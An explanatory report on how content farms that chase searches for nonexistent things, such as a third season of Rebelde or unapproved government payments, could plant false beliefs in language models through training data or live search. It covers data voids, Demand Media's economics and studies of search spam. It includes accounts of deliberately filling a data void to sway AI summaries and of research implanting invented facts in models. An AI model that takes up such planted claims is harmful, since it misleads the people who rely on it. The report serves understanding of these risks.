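# Content Farms, Popular Searches and False Beliefs in Language Models

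## How could a popular search lead to a false belief in a language model?

Content farms are publishers that produce web pages cheaply and in bulk. They choose subjects by how often people search for them and how much advertising revenue they bring in. People also search for things that do not exist, such as a sequel that no studio has made or a government payment that no legislature has approved, and content farms write about those too. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that comes mostly from the web. If that text includes the content farms' pages, the models may come to believe them.

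The Mexican teen drama *Rebelde* ran on Netflix for two seasons in 2022, with sixteen episodes in all. Kasey Moore reported its cancellation in *‘Rebelde’ Canceled at Netflix; Won’t Return for Season 3*, citing an interview in which one of the actors recalled the producers telling the cast that there would be no third season. Viewers still wanted to know when season 3 would come out, and some sites gave release dates. One site, which runs countdown clocks for Netflix shows, gave July 2024, a date that Moore dismissed as nonsense in *Are The Release Dates on Whenetflix.com True?*

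Another site published *Rebelde Season 3 Release Date*, under a longer headline that includes the claim that Netflix "Confirms Teen Drama is not Cancelled". The writer then admits that Netflix has made no statement, repeats a remark that an actor supposedly made to a magazine, and guesses that the season will come out in the second quarter of 2023. Later, the writer invites fans to enjoy "the first three seasons" on Netflix and mentions the cliffhanger at the end of season 3. The page therefore presents the same season as both upcoming and already released. The writer may have confused the show with the 2004 telenovela, which had three seasons. The page ends with a list of search phrases, including "rebelde season 4" and "bridgerton season 3".

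That third season is a false existence claim: a statement that something nonexistent exists, or that someone can do what nobody can.

### How the searcher finds the page

Google's search engine works in three stages. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and download the pages they find. Other programs analyse the text and enter it in an index, which Google has likened to the one at the back of a book, with an entry for every word. When somebody types a query, the engine looks up matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors meant to capture relevance and quality.

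A page with the words "Rebelde", "season 3" and "release date" in its title matches the query very well, whether or not *Rebelde* has a third season. If the season existed, the page would have to compete with Netflix's announcement and with articles in the entertainment press. But Netflix never commissioned it, and few people write articles to report that a season hasn't been commissioned, so the page has little competition. Researchers call a query for which little or no reliable material exists a data void.

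Google (2022) gave publishers a list of warning signs that they were writing for search engines rather than for people. One sign was a page that offers a release date for a film or show when nobody has confirmed one.

### How a page could get into a model

A developer first trains a language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl uses its own crawlers and not Google's ranking, so a page that Google has pushed far down its results can still be in the archive. Developers choose which pages to keep using quality filters, which are rules or trained classifiers.

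Pretraining itself is practice at predicting the next word. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Rebelde season 3 will arrive in July 2024". Given the words up to "in", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Say it gives "July" one per cent. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is about 4.6. It then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, very slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. At a probability of fifty per cent the penalty would be about 0.7. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the whole objective in one line:

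L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of text that the corpus comes from, p̂ is the model's distribution, and E takes the average over texts x. The formula has no term for whether a text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, likewise explains that the statements in the corpus aren't labeled true or false, and that the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

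Training on a sentence that gives a July date for a third season of *Rebelde* usually leaves the model with a tendency rather than a stored copy of the sentence and its source. Words about a date in July become slightly more likely to follow words about a third season. One page should have little effect, but many pages with the same claim change the model's weights in the same direction. After pretraining, developers train the model further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions helpfully and, ideally, to admit when it does not know the answer.

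Many chatbots also search the web when they answer, so a false page can mislead them even if they were never trained on it. Willison (2024), in *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, describes a search for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*. Google's AI-written summary presented the sequel as real, with directors and a release date that had already passed. No such film exists, and the summary drew on a wiki where fans post ideas for films. Some readers objected that the model had only done its job of summarising the pages it was given. Willison agreed that the error didn't come from the model's weights, as such errors usually do, but blamed the larger system for giving the model that page.

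The two routes need different remedies. Taking down the wiki page removes the summary's source as soon as the search index updates, but taking down the *Rebelde* page after a developer has trained on it doesn't change the model's weights.

### What it means for a model to believe something

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have beliefs. A modest definition is enough for the question of content farms: a model believes a claim if it consistently affirms the claim across differently worded questions, without a prompt that tells it to assume the claim. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) draws on a similar definition by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, by which a model believes P if it "consistently outputs P", or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly about P.

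Others want more than consistent answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a representation inside the model, and propose that it counts as belief-like only if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, stay with outward behaviour but turn the matter into a problem of prediction. They treat a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree to which the model takes something to be true. They put many different prompts to the model, estimate z from its answers to some of them, and check whether z predicts its answers to the rest. For a yes-or-no decision they assume

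logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(x) is log(x/(1−x)), and α and β can differ from prompt to prompt. One wording may draw a yes more easily than another, but with a positive β the chance of a yes has to rise with z under every wording. If no single number reproduces the pattern of answers, there is not much point in saying that the model has a belief on the subject.

A chatbot with live search switched off might tell a fan that season 3 of *Rebelde* came out in July 2024. To find out whether the model believes this, a tester would ask again in other words, then ask both whether *Rebelde* has a third season and whether it ended after its second. A model that answers yes to both is just agreeing with whoever asks. The tester could also check a consequence of the belief by asking how many episodes there are altogether. An answer of sixteen fits two seasons, so it would be evidence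 that the model doesn't believe there is a third.

Questions about a claim's consequences are harder to answer by rote. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put such questions to models they had trained to accept invented facts, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal figure is 350°F). They asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries without mentioning the claim, and gave the models tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. They also had a second model argue against the claim over several turns of conversation, to see whether the trained model would drop it.

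The proviso about prompts is needed because most chatbots will write as though *Rebelde* had a third season if a user tells them to. Smolin and Wilder raise the related question of whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to one running copy of it that has been given particular text. The *Encanto* summary is evidence about one copy that was given a misleading wiki page. The suspicion about content farms concerns the trained model, and therefore every conversation with it.

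### The suspected path

For a popular search to end in a false belief of this kind, four things have to happen.

1. **Demand brings pages into being.** People search for a third season, and publishers write pages that they would not have written otherwise. If the pages had some other cause, for instance fans who write down what they hope for, then search demand would be a poor guide to where the false claims are.
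2. **The pages survive filtering.** The *Rebelde* page has headings, a table and paragraphs of reasonable length in mostly correct English. A filter that looks for such features has little reason to drop it. To catch the false claim, a filter would need to know something about Netflix's schedule.
3. **Training on the pages shifts belief.** The corpus may also contain Moore's report of the cancellation, and pages that mention two seasons in passing. The false pages have to outweigh these. That is easier where the truth is scarce: *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points out that a false continuation can become likelier than the true one when correct facts are rare in the training text, or when writers express them inconsistently.
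4. **Later training does not undo the shift.** Developers can use post-training against well-known misconceptions. It is doubtful that anyone has written a correction about season 3 of *Rebelde*, though more general training in admitting ignorance might do the job anyway.

The path fails if any of its four steps fails completely, but a partial failure may not stop it. A filter could discard nine in ten content-farm pages, and the rest might still be most of what the corpus contains about a third season of an obscure show. The corpus's end date also matters. News of the cancellation came out in May 2023, so a corpus that ended that March could contain plenty of speculation about season 3 and no correction.

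### Other routes to the same falsehood

Even if a model affirms the third season under every test, the idea may not have come from a content farm.

The worry is that a model may copy a false claim from web pages in its training data. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions meant to elicit popular errors from models, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for such mistakes. Kalai and colleagues use the older phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

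Or the model may have generalised from similar things that are real. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce some false statements even if every sentence in the corpus were true. A model learns what plausible text looks like, and when a fact follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, plausible falsehoods look just like true statements. Successful teen dramas on Netflix often get a third season. The writer of the *Rebelde* page reasons this way, citing *Elite* and *Sex Education* as shows that Netflix renewed. A model that had never been trained on the page could produce the same sentence by the same analogy.

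The claim can also come from the question. "When is season 3 out?" contains a false presupposition, an untrue assumption built into the question, that there is a third season. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives the standard example, "Who is the king of France now?" Willison made up the saying "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", asked Google what it meant, and got a serious explanation, though no page had to spread the saying first. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, makes a useful distinction between asking whether a thing exists and asking about its attributes, which assumes that it exists. If the model mentions the third season only when answering the second kind of question, it does not believe the season exists, by the definition above.

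Copying and generalising are harder to tell apart because both can produce a stable belief, but the details of a model's answers can help. A model that gives July 2024, the date on the countdown site, probably learned it from that site or from someone who repeated it. A model that is equally prone to attributing a third season to cancelled shows that no content farm ever covered is more likely to be generalising. Some false claims are hard to explain in any simple way, such as many chatbots' insistence that a seahorse emoji exists.

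### Why it matters that models make the same mistake

When Kalai and colleagues asked a chatbot three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Anyone who asks such a question twice will notice that something is wrong. An error is systematic when the same wrong answer recurs, and this is troublesome when different models give that answer. A fan who doubts one chatbot's answer about *Rebelde* may well ask another. If both give July 2024, the second answer looks like confirmation, although both may come from the same countdown clock.

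Two models will sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) puts this chance at one in three when both models pick at random from the three wrong options of a multiple-choice question. The chance is much lower for an invented release date, since two models that each picked a month at random from a two-year span would agree one time in twenty-four. A shared wrong month is therefore fairly good evidence of a shared cause.

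Several models may share a false belief because they were trained on the same false pages. Competing developers train on much of the same public web, and a false page in Common Crawl is available to all of them. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors that several models have in common, lists similar post-training and similar architecture as possible explanations alongside overlapping data. Two models built in similar ways could both infer from *Elite*'s third season that *Rebelde* would get one too, even if neither was trained on a page that said so.

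## Why does it pay to publish pages about things that do not exist?

Publishers were choosing subjects from search data long before language models could write the articles. The best-documented is Demand Media, a company in Santa Monica, California, that launched in 2006 and filled eHow and other websites with short how-to articles and videos. Demand worked backwards, as Poynter (2009) put it. It estimated what each piece would earn before anyone wrote it, whereas most publishers produce something and hope that it earns money.

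### How Demand Media chose its subjects

The *Wired* journalist Daniel Roth described the method in 2009, and Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* reproduces the main passage. A program combined three kinds of data: large numbers of search terms that Demand bought from search engines, internet providers and marketing firms; how much advertisers would pay to appear on pages with those terms; and how many web pages already used them. Demand needed the last figure because an article that ended up on the fifth page of Google's results wasn't worth paying for.

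This produced a phrase such as "butterfly cake". Another program then looked for longer searches containing those words to find out what people wanted to know. It also checked how much similar titles had earned. Titles with "best" or "how to" did well, while "history of" put off advertisers' customers. Each subject that passed had a "lifetime value", the dollar amount Demand expected the page to earn.

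People got involved only after that, and Roth described their steps for the butterfly cake in an interview with WNYC Studios. A proofreader turned the search words into "How to Make Cake Decorating Butterflies" for eight cents, and another changed that to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating" for another eight. A freelance writer picked the title from a list and wrote the article for $15. A copy editor got $2.50. Demand was producing about 4,000 articles and videos a day this way, and by the second quarter of 2010 it was producing more than 5,700, according to the stock-market filing quoted in CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. Roth added that the program's titles were worth five times as much as those experienced editors had come up with.

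The wording of searches mattered more than readers' needs. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* found separate eHow articles titled "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards", apparently because people searched for both phrases.

Nobody seems to have checked whether a title made sense, either. Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, spent about forty hours writing for Demand in July 2010 and described it in Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010). Among some 270,000 available titles, most paying between $3 and $15, he found "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". His draft advised readers to rent some ponies. An editor sent it back because the title specified a ride without a pony. His next draft suggested animatronic ponies, yaks and dromedaries, and the editor rejected it because it lacked an authority who recommended hiring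 a yak. Demand did check what its writers put in an article, but it didn't let them reject the premise of the title.

The evidence that all this paid is weaker than Demand's fame suggests. In its filing, Demand projected that every dollar spent on written articles in the third quarter of 2008 would bring back $1.58, but this was a forecast by a company about to sell shares, and Demand lost $22 million in 2009. Investors still valued it at $1.9 billion the day after the shares went on sale in January 2011, more than the New York Times Company, according to a magazine extract on RealClearMarkets.

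### The sum

Suppose that people search for the release date of a third season 20,000 times a month. One site's page gets 10 per cent of the clicks, and advertising brings in $10 per thousand visits. Then the page earns

20,000 × 0.10 × $10 / 1,000 = $20 a month

and an article that cost $15 has paid for itself in just over three weeks. These numbers are invented, but the advertising rate is realistic for the period: Demand took in $11.81 per thousand page views in the first half of 2010, according to Vator's *Demand Media files for IPO* (2010).

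More generally, the profit on a page is

s × c × r × m − k

where s is the number of searches a month, c the share of them that end in a visit to the page, r the revenue per visit, m the number of months for which the page keeps earning, and k the cost of producing it. No term stands for whether the season exists. Truth can affect the result only indirectly, for instance if false pages get fewer clicks or if checking the facts adds to the cost.

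Small audiences can be enough if m is large. Los Angeles Business Journal's *Will an IPO Still Be In Demand* (2011) reported that Demand expected its articles to bring in advertising revenue for up to 5.4 years. With the same invented click share and advertising rate, a subject with only 300 searches a month earns 30 cents a month, or about $19 over 5.4 years, which still covers a $15 article. A high r can also make up for a small audience. Demand's chief innovation officer, Byron Reese, told Roth that the company's most valuable title was "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?". Advertisers bid $15 or $20 a click on "donate a car", and he put the chance that a reader would click at 17 per cent. That makes at least $2.55 per reader before Google takes its share, so a dozen or so readers would pay for the article.

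Language models have cut k. Suppose a model writes the article for ten cents, another invented figure. The page then needs 100 searches over its lifetime to break even, instead of the 15,000 it needed at $15. In MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*, Steven Brill, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, said in 2023 that AI-written news sites cost even less to run than earlier content farms. NewsGuard had found 150 such sites by then. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) put the number at more than 3,000, and The Decoder reported that it had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Some of that growth may reflect better detection, since the 2026 count comes from a new automated system, which NewsGuard wants to sell. But such a large fall in costs has probably brought in more publishers too.

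The fall in cost matters most for obscure subjects. A $15 article about a nonexistent season of a minor show would never have paid for itself if only a few hundred people were going to search for it. A cheaper one might, and a pretraining corpus is likely to contain little else about such subjects.

### How often do people search for things that do not exist?

Researchers have mostly counted questions with any kind of false presupposition, a broader category than questions about things that do not exist. Much of the work uses Natural Questions, which *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes as a collection of past Google searches that its makers paired with Wikipedia articles.

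About half of those questions have no answer in the article that goes with them. To find out why, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, randomly sampled 100 unanswerable questions that use a word such as "who", "what" or "when" and for which all five of the collection's annotators had failed to find an answer. Two of the researchers read each question against its article and agreed that 30 contained a presupposition the article didn't support. One was "what is the stock symbol for mars candy". Mars isn't publicly traded, so it has no stock symbol. Questions with words like "who" or "what" make up about 69 per cent of the collection, so the researchers estimated that unsupported presuppositions account for about 21 per cent of all the unanswerable questions.

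That figure is a share of unanswerable questions only, though Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, cite it as a share of all natural questions. Only about half of Natural Questions is unanswerable, so the share of the whole would be closer to 11 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because a presupposition that one Wikipedia article fails to support may still be true. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, counted only presuppositions that are false as a matter of general knowledge, and put them at under 5 per cent of Natural Questions. They suspect that the collection's heavy filtering keeps the number low.

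Yu and colleagues found far more in their own material, questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators compared each question with the reply that had the most upvotes, and judged that 25 per cent had a false presupposition. Other researchers who used the same forum had found 10 per cent, because they left out questions that the reply rejected only in part. Most of these questions misdescribe something real, such as by asking how power stations store current, which they don't do. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of the false presuppositions by type, only three were about the existence of something. At that rate, about 1.5 per cent of the forum's questions would have a false presupposition of this type, but three cases are too few for a precise estimate.

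A later test set called (QA)², which Najoung Kim and colleagues published in 2023, also consists of real search queries. According to Wang and colleagues, false presuppositions are more common in it than in ordinary use, so it can't be used to estimate how often people's searches contain them. For their own estimate, they labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false presupposition in about 13.

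Searches for things that do not exist are probably a small part of the total, perhaps one per cent or a few per cent. But Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and one per cent of that is 50 billion. A content farm needs only some nonexistent things to be popular.

### Why so few pages compete for these searches

Demand's program counted existing pages because competition reduces a page's share of the clicks. A page in a data void has hardly any competition. Michael Golebiewski, who works on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term and developed the idea with the social scientist danah boyd. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. A search for it on Bing or Google led mostly to pages from services that automatically generate one for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd argue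 that anybody could get a new page onto the first screen of results with a little optimisation. That position matters because fewer than 3 per cent of queries on Bing lead the user to a second page.

A contest in 2004 had already shown how quickly people can fill such a gap when there is a reward. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) recalls that the organisers made up the phrase "nigritude ultramarine", which appeared nowhere on the web, and offered prizes to whoever could rank first for it. New pages using the phrase appeared daily. A blogger won by asking his readers to link to his post, and he was still at the top fifteen years later.

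Harrold-Oklaunion does exist, and the same searches also turned up a few news stories and court records. But nobody has a reason to publish the truth about a nonexistent season until somebody asks. Kim and colleagues point out that people rarely write down negative facts, which is why a search program may not find a sentence saying that Mars has no stock symbol. Governments, for example, don't publish lists of the payments they aren't making. A denial usually appears after the false version has been around long enough for someone to notice, and by then there may be dozens of false pages.

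In a 2019 report, which Nieman Lab quotes at length, Golebiewski and boyd distinguish several kinds of data void. One kind, which fits cancelled television well, forms when writers stop producing pages about a term long before people stop searching for it. Golebiewski and boyd were mainly worried about political manipulators, who have more incentive to publish than the people who would correct them. They think taking down the bad pages doesn't help much, because new ones can fill the same gap unless somebody publishes something better.

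### Release dates

Whenetflix.com, the countdown site that gave July 2024 for *Rebelde*, did the same with other shows. Moore found it listing a second season of *Self Made*, a limited series, for March 2025 with four episodes. It listed *Everything Now* as returning on 3 October 2024, though Netflix hadn't renewed it. He guesses that the owners assume a renewal and add a year for production. They also leave their dates up after Netflix announces the real ones. Moore runs a competing site and has an interest in discrediting this one, and the owners never answered his email, so their motives can only be inferred. The dates themselves can be checked. In 2021 the site gave 18 March as the release date for the second season of *Feel Good*, but the season didn't come out that day.

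One of his examples doesn't fit the idea that sites make pages for searches that are already popular. The site gave a date for a second season of *Griselda*, another limited series, before Netflix had released the first. Hardly anyone can have been searching for that date yet. It looks as if the owners made a page for every title and waited for people to search for it, which is sensible when a page costs almost nothing to make. Search demand still explains why such a site earns money, but it is a less reliable guide to which pages the site will contain.

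### An update that never happened

Search engine optimisation (SEO), the trade that tries to get pages ranked higher, is itself a market for false pages. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes asking the AI search service Perplexity for the latest SEO news in 2025. The answer described a "Perspective" update, a major change Google had supposedly made to its ranking that September. Ray, who follows these updates for a living, knew it had not happened. Both sources Perplexity cited were posts on SEO agencies' blogs.

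Google's public list of ranking updates includes a spam update that began on 26 August 2025 and ran for nearly 27 days. The next update on the list is a core update on 11 December.

The false account is nonetheless very detailed. *Google's September 2025 Update* (Yhuel, 2025), which an advertising firm published in late November, lists "Expertise Depth", "User Journey Completion" and "Fresh Perspective Value" as the update's three pillars. The same names appear in LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update*, on the business site BizStim and on the blog of Jazel Auto, a car-trade firm. Four writers would not have invented the same names independently, so they must have copied one another or a common source. Ray's theory is that one AI-written article made the update up and automated sites then copied it. She doesn't identify the original, but the matching names fit her theory.

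Website owners wanted an explanation. LeadAdvisors' article describes owners whose traffic seemed to collapse in late September, and attributes part of the drop to a change in how Google reports its figures. Yhuel begins by assuming that her readers have come because the update hit their sites. Neither firm needs much advertising revenue from such a page, because the page can bring in customers. Yhuel's article ends by inviting readers to book a call with an expert. In the sum, r is the value of a possible client, which is much more than a cent.

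Ray then tried filling a void herself. In January 2026 she published an invented update on her own blog, with the detail that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours Google's AI summaries were repeating it, although hers was the only page that made the claim. (She has since deleted it.)

### Payments that nobody approved

Publishers of pages about invented government payments make money when people click, as a leaflet from Services Australia (2026) explains. Such pages are common enough that governments publish denials. Services Australia's *Fake information about Centrelink payments* (2025) says there are no bonuses of $750, $1,800 or $4,100 for people on Centrelink, Australia's welfare programme. The Nightly's *Services Australia warns Aussies as fake $890 Centrelink bonus payment clickbait scam* adds another amount and notes that some pages offered the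 Australian payment to US citizens. National Seniors Australia's *Warning over fictitious Centrelink payments* says the articles look AI-generated.

The American version of these pages promises a new stimulus check. FOX 35 Orlando's *Stimulus payment March 2026, IRS direct deposit relief, tariff dividend* (2026) confirmed that Congress hasn't authorised a new round since the pandemic payments of 2021. In *No, Social Security Beneficiaries Are Not Getting a Fourth Stimulus Check*, an article from AARP, an American organisation for older people, McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard calls imminent checks a staple of content farms. She says the people running such a site notice that searches for a topic are rising and publish a page on it, and other sites follow. Automated systems buy the advertising space with little regard for what is on the page. Hers is the most direct testimony that searches prompt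 these pages, though she monitors the sites and doesn't run one.

### Could an honest page earn as much?

Advertising income explains why publishers write about things that do not exist, but not why they claim that those things exist. A page titled "Rebelde season 3: cancelled" would match the same searches as a page announcing the season, and could carry the same advertisements. Moore's site works much like this, and so do the AARP and FOX 35 articles for people who have heard about a payment and want to know when it will come.

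One reason is that accurate articles cost more to produce. Spangler's first article for Demand, on the medicinal uses of a plant, took him three hours and earned $15. He soon learned to look for easy subjects and skimp on research, and finished an article on lawnmower recalls in about twenty minutes. When the fee is fixed, time spent checking facts lowers the writer's hourly pay. AI makes checking even more expensive relative to writing. If a model writes the article for ten cents, and a person on $20 an hour spends fifteen minutes finding out whether the season exists, the checking costs $5, fifty times as much as the writing.

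Good news may also get more clicks. *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* studied yes-or-no questions about health, using a survey and a search engine's logs, among other things. Searchers favoured positive information over negative more than physicians' answers to the same questions justified. Television viewers may not behave like people with a medical worry, but a fan who wants a third season may well prefer a result that promises one.

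Whoever published Bobby's article *IRS Approves $2,000 Direct Deposit for January 2026* seems to have thought that a page about a nonexistent payment would be profitable. The article explains at length, and mostly accurately, that the IRS has approved no such payment, and it even warns about articles "written for traffic rather than accuracy". It wrongly counts a $2,000 check among the pandemic payments, whose three rounds paid up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400. The end of the page still contains a chatbot's offer to supply alternative headlines, followed by the words "Payment Sent" and "Check Status". The publisher therefore had an honest article and still gave it a false headline, though only the publisher knows how many extra clicks that brought. A language model trained on the page would be trained on one false headline and several dozen true sentences.

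False pages are also easier to multiply. One honest article can debunk every rumored government payment, but a content farm can publish a separate false page for each amount, such as $750, $890, $1,800 and $4,100, and add another next month. There would therefore be more false pages than honest ones even if each page earned the same.

The risk of a bad reputation does little to deter content farms, because they rely on people who arrive from a search, read one page and leave. They have few regular readers to disappoint, whereas Moore will lose viewers who catch him inventing dates. But content farms do depend on Google, which can reduce c for a whole site at once and has repeatedly tried to do so.

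## What have studies of search spam and content farms measured?

Google made its first large move against content farms in February 2011, a month after Demand Media went public, by lowering the ranking of sites with thin or copied text. Google said the change, which became known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of searches in the United States. That figure counts searches whose results changed, whether or not the results improved. Demand Media's site eHow came through the first version fairly well but lost ground when a second followed in April.

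In August 2022 Google began a series of "helpful content" updates. Its advice to publishers on the first update included the warning about unconfirmed release dates. In March 2024 it added a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings. It also added one against "site reputation abuse", in which a well-regarded site hosts another company's pages so that its reputation helps them rank. Google later said its efforts had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 per cent. It didn't explain how it had measured this, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

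These rules cover a publisher's purpose and methods rather than accuracy. In Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, Google says it acts against content made mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI produced it. A false release date doesn't by itself break that rule.

The rule on hosted pages led to a dispute with the European Commission. Many newspapers and magazines earn money from pages supplied by commercial partners, such as voucher codes and shopping advice, and some complained that Google was demoting them. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was treating publishers fairly under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. Google called the investigation misguided and said the rule protects users from spam. The dispute is about access to search results and the income it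 brings, and has little to do with the accuracy of the pages.

### Product reviews, followed for a year

The most thorough outside check on Google's updates is *Is Google Getting Worse?*, by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They put "best" in front of product categories from two public lists, which gave them 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". For each query, they collected the top twenty results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes searches on to Google. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, collecting 6.6 million results in total.

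The researchers chose product reviews because of affiliate links, which lead to a shop that pays the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys. The owner therefore earns money by recommending a product, whether or not anyone has tried it.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, an academic search engine that covers ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of popular web pages. ChatNoir ranks pages with a standard formula, BM25, which scores a page higher if it contains the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. Publishers have no reason to optimise their pages for ChatNoir, so its results give some idea of what a search would return if nobody were trying to manipulate the ranking.

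Affiliate links appeared on 29 per cent of the pages from Google, 42 per cent of those from Bing and 41 per cent of those from DuckDuckGo, whose results closely resembled Bing's. The figure was 18 per cent for ChatNoir and only 2.35 per cent for ClueWeb22 as a whole. The comparison with ClueWeb22 makes the search engines look worse than they are, because most web pages have nothing to do with products.

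Even the comparison with ChatNoir needs an adjustment, because ChatNoir was worse at finding reviews. A simple keyword test classed 39 per cent of its results as reviews, against 54 per cent for Google and 59 per cent for Bing. If affiliate links rise in proportion to reviews, then ChatNoir with Google's share of reviews would have had them on

18 × 54 / 39 ≈ 25 per cent

of its pages, not far short of Google's 29. The same sum for Bing gives 27 per cent, well below the actual 42. On this rough reckoning, Bing had a serious problem with affiliate pages and Google a smaller one.

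The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 sites from the Google results, they judged seven to be review farms, which publish low-effort lists of products, and four to be plain spam. Only one was dedicated to real product tests. Fourteen were magazines and other editorial sites, which were also the most common type among sites newly entering the top thirty. Some of these sites keep a low-quality review section alongside their main work, which resembles the arrangement Google targeted the following year with its rule on hosted pages.

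### What the page features reveal

Bevendorff and colleagues measured each page's length, reading ease, headings, images, links and web address, among other things. To measure repetition they used the type-token ratio:

number of different words / total number of words

"The best anvil is the best anvil" has four different words out of seven, so its ratio of different words to total words is about 0.57. Reviews with affiliate links had the lowest ratios, and pages that were not reviews and had no affiliate links had the highest. The researchers regard a low ratio as a strong sign of lower quality.

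The ratio may be a weaker sign than they think. It tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, and the highest-ranked pages were also the longest. A list of ten anvils also has to repeat "anvil", however good the advice is.

Pages nearer the top of the results had more affiliate links and simpler text on average. The correlation between rank and the number of affiliate links was −0.99, but this is a correlation across twenty averages, one for each position in the results, and averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual pages. The researchers say they can't use their features to predict where any particular page will rank.

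None of these features depends on whether a page is true. A review rewritten to recommend the worst anvil instead of the best would have the same number of affiliate links and nearly the same type-token ratio. And because anvils exist, a page about them can't make the mistake that the *Rebelde* page makes, though it can give bad advice.

### How long the updates worked

Google released eleven substantial updates during the year of data collection. The largest drop in review spam came between the first collection, in August 2022, and the second, two months later. Google released both a helpful content update and a product reviews update in those two months, so the study can't separate their effects. Several spam sites disappeared completely. Further updates in February and April 2023 again reduced the number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages, but the number gradually rose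 again between updates.

Outright spam sites usually lasted only a short time. Review farms lasted longer, often disappearing for a while after an update and then coming back. The most extreme pages in Bing's results declined later and by more. The 95th percentile of affiliate links per page fell by almost 70 per cent between February and August 2023. Bing discloses less about its updates, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had acted against spam or had only benefited when Google's updates put some spammers out of business.

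404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* made a stronger claim than the researchers did. They concluded that Google's results had improved somewhat on affiliate spam over the year, although the text on the pages had become more repetitive on all the search engines. They describe a contest in which spam enters the results, an update removes some of it, and the spammers adjust.

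A content farm can make money under these conditions. If a page costs ten cents, it may earn that back in the weeks before the next update.

### Are optimised pages less accurate?

A group in Hamburg has tested whether a program can recognise optimised pages and whether those pages are worse. If optimisation were a sign of unreliable content, researchers could look for it instead of checking facts.

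Lewandowski, Sünkler and Yagci (2021), in *The influence of search engine optimization on Google's results*, built a tool that examines a page's code for traces of optimisation, such as SEO software, a written page description or a fast loading time. The tool also uses lists of websites they had classified by hand. They applied it to 256,853 results from 1,914 queries and found that a large share of the pages Google returns are at least probably optimised. On their project page, Search Studies' *SEO Effect*, they write that this fits what SEO professionals had told them, namely that a site can hardly become visible without optimisation.

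Search optimisation is a poor way to recognise a content farm, because newspapers optimise their pages too. The Hamburg tool automatically counts journalistic sites as optimised.

Optimisation aimed specifically at getting a page into AI-written answers is still much less common. The detector in *GEO-Flag* (2026) found it on 8.14 per cent of pages from Google Search and 9.09 per cent of pages retrieved by Google's chatbot Gemini. Among pages with a 2026 modification date, the shares were higher, at 13.5 and 18.2 per cent respectively.

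For *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?* (2022), Schultheiß, Häußler and Lewandowski searched Google for fifteen well-known diseases and conditions, including acne and epilepsy. From the results they took 100 clearly optimised pages and 100 clearly non-optimised ones, leaving out the large group in between. Fifty members of the public each rated four pages for qualities such as trustworthiness, objectivity and expertise, using sliders from "not at all" to "extremely". Eleven medical librarians each rated ten pages, and also judged their accuracy and balance.

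Only expertise differed significantly. The public gave the optimised pages 69.7 points out of 100 for it and the others 75.8, and the librarians' scores were 67.1 and 77.0. The p-value was 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested each quality separately. With seven independent tests and no real differences at all, the chance that at least one would pass that threshold is

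1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30 per cent

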